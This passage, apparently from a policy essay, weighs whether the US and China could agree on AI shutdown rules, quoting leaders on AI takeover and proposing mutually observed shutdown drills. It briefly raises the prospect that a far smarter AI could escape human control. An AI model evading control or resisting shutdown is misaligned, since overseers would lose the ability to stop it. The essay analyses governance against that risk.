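Public statements from Washington give little reason to expect the United States to accept a common rule. Trump called an AI takeover a hoax in September and worried in November that the technology might be "too super". Bessent attributes the danger to Chinese models, which is a reason to outpace China rather than to stop. Both men think the United States must win the AI race. Chinese officials talk more consistently about human control, but they too reject a slowdown. Outsiders cannot tell how they would act if they expected to win.

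Some people in the industry fear that even a willing developer couldn't keep control. Wang wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, a shutdown rule would protect people only from weaker systems, and leaders would need a reason not to build stronger ones.

Both governments could still find it in their interest to strike a limited bargain in which each makes its large developers hold shutdown drills and lets the other side observe them. If each side prefers to comply as long as the other does (an assurance game), observing the drills could help both keep complying. It would do much less to restrain a leader who thought his country was a few weeks from winning.
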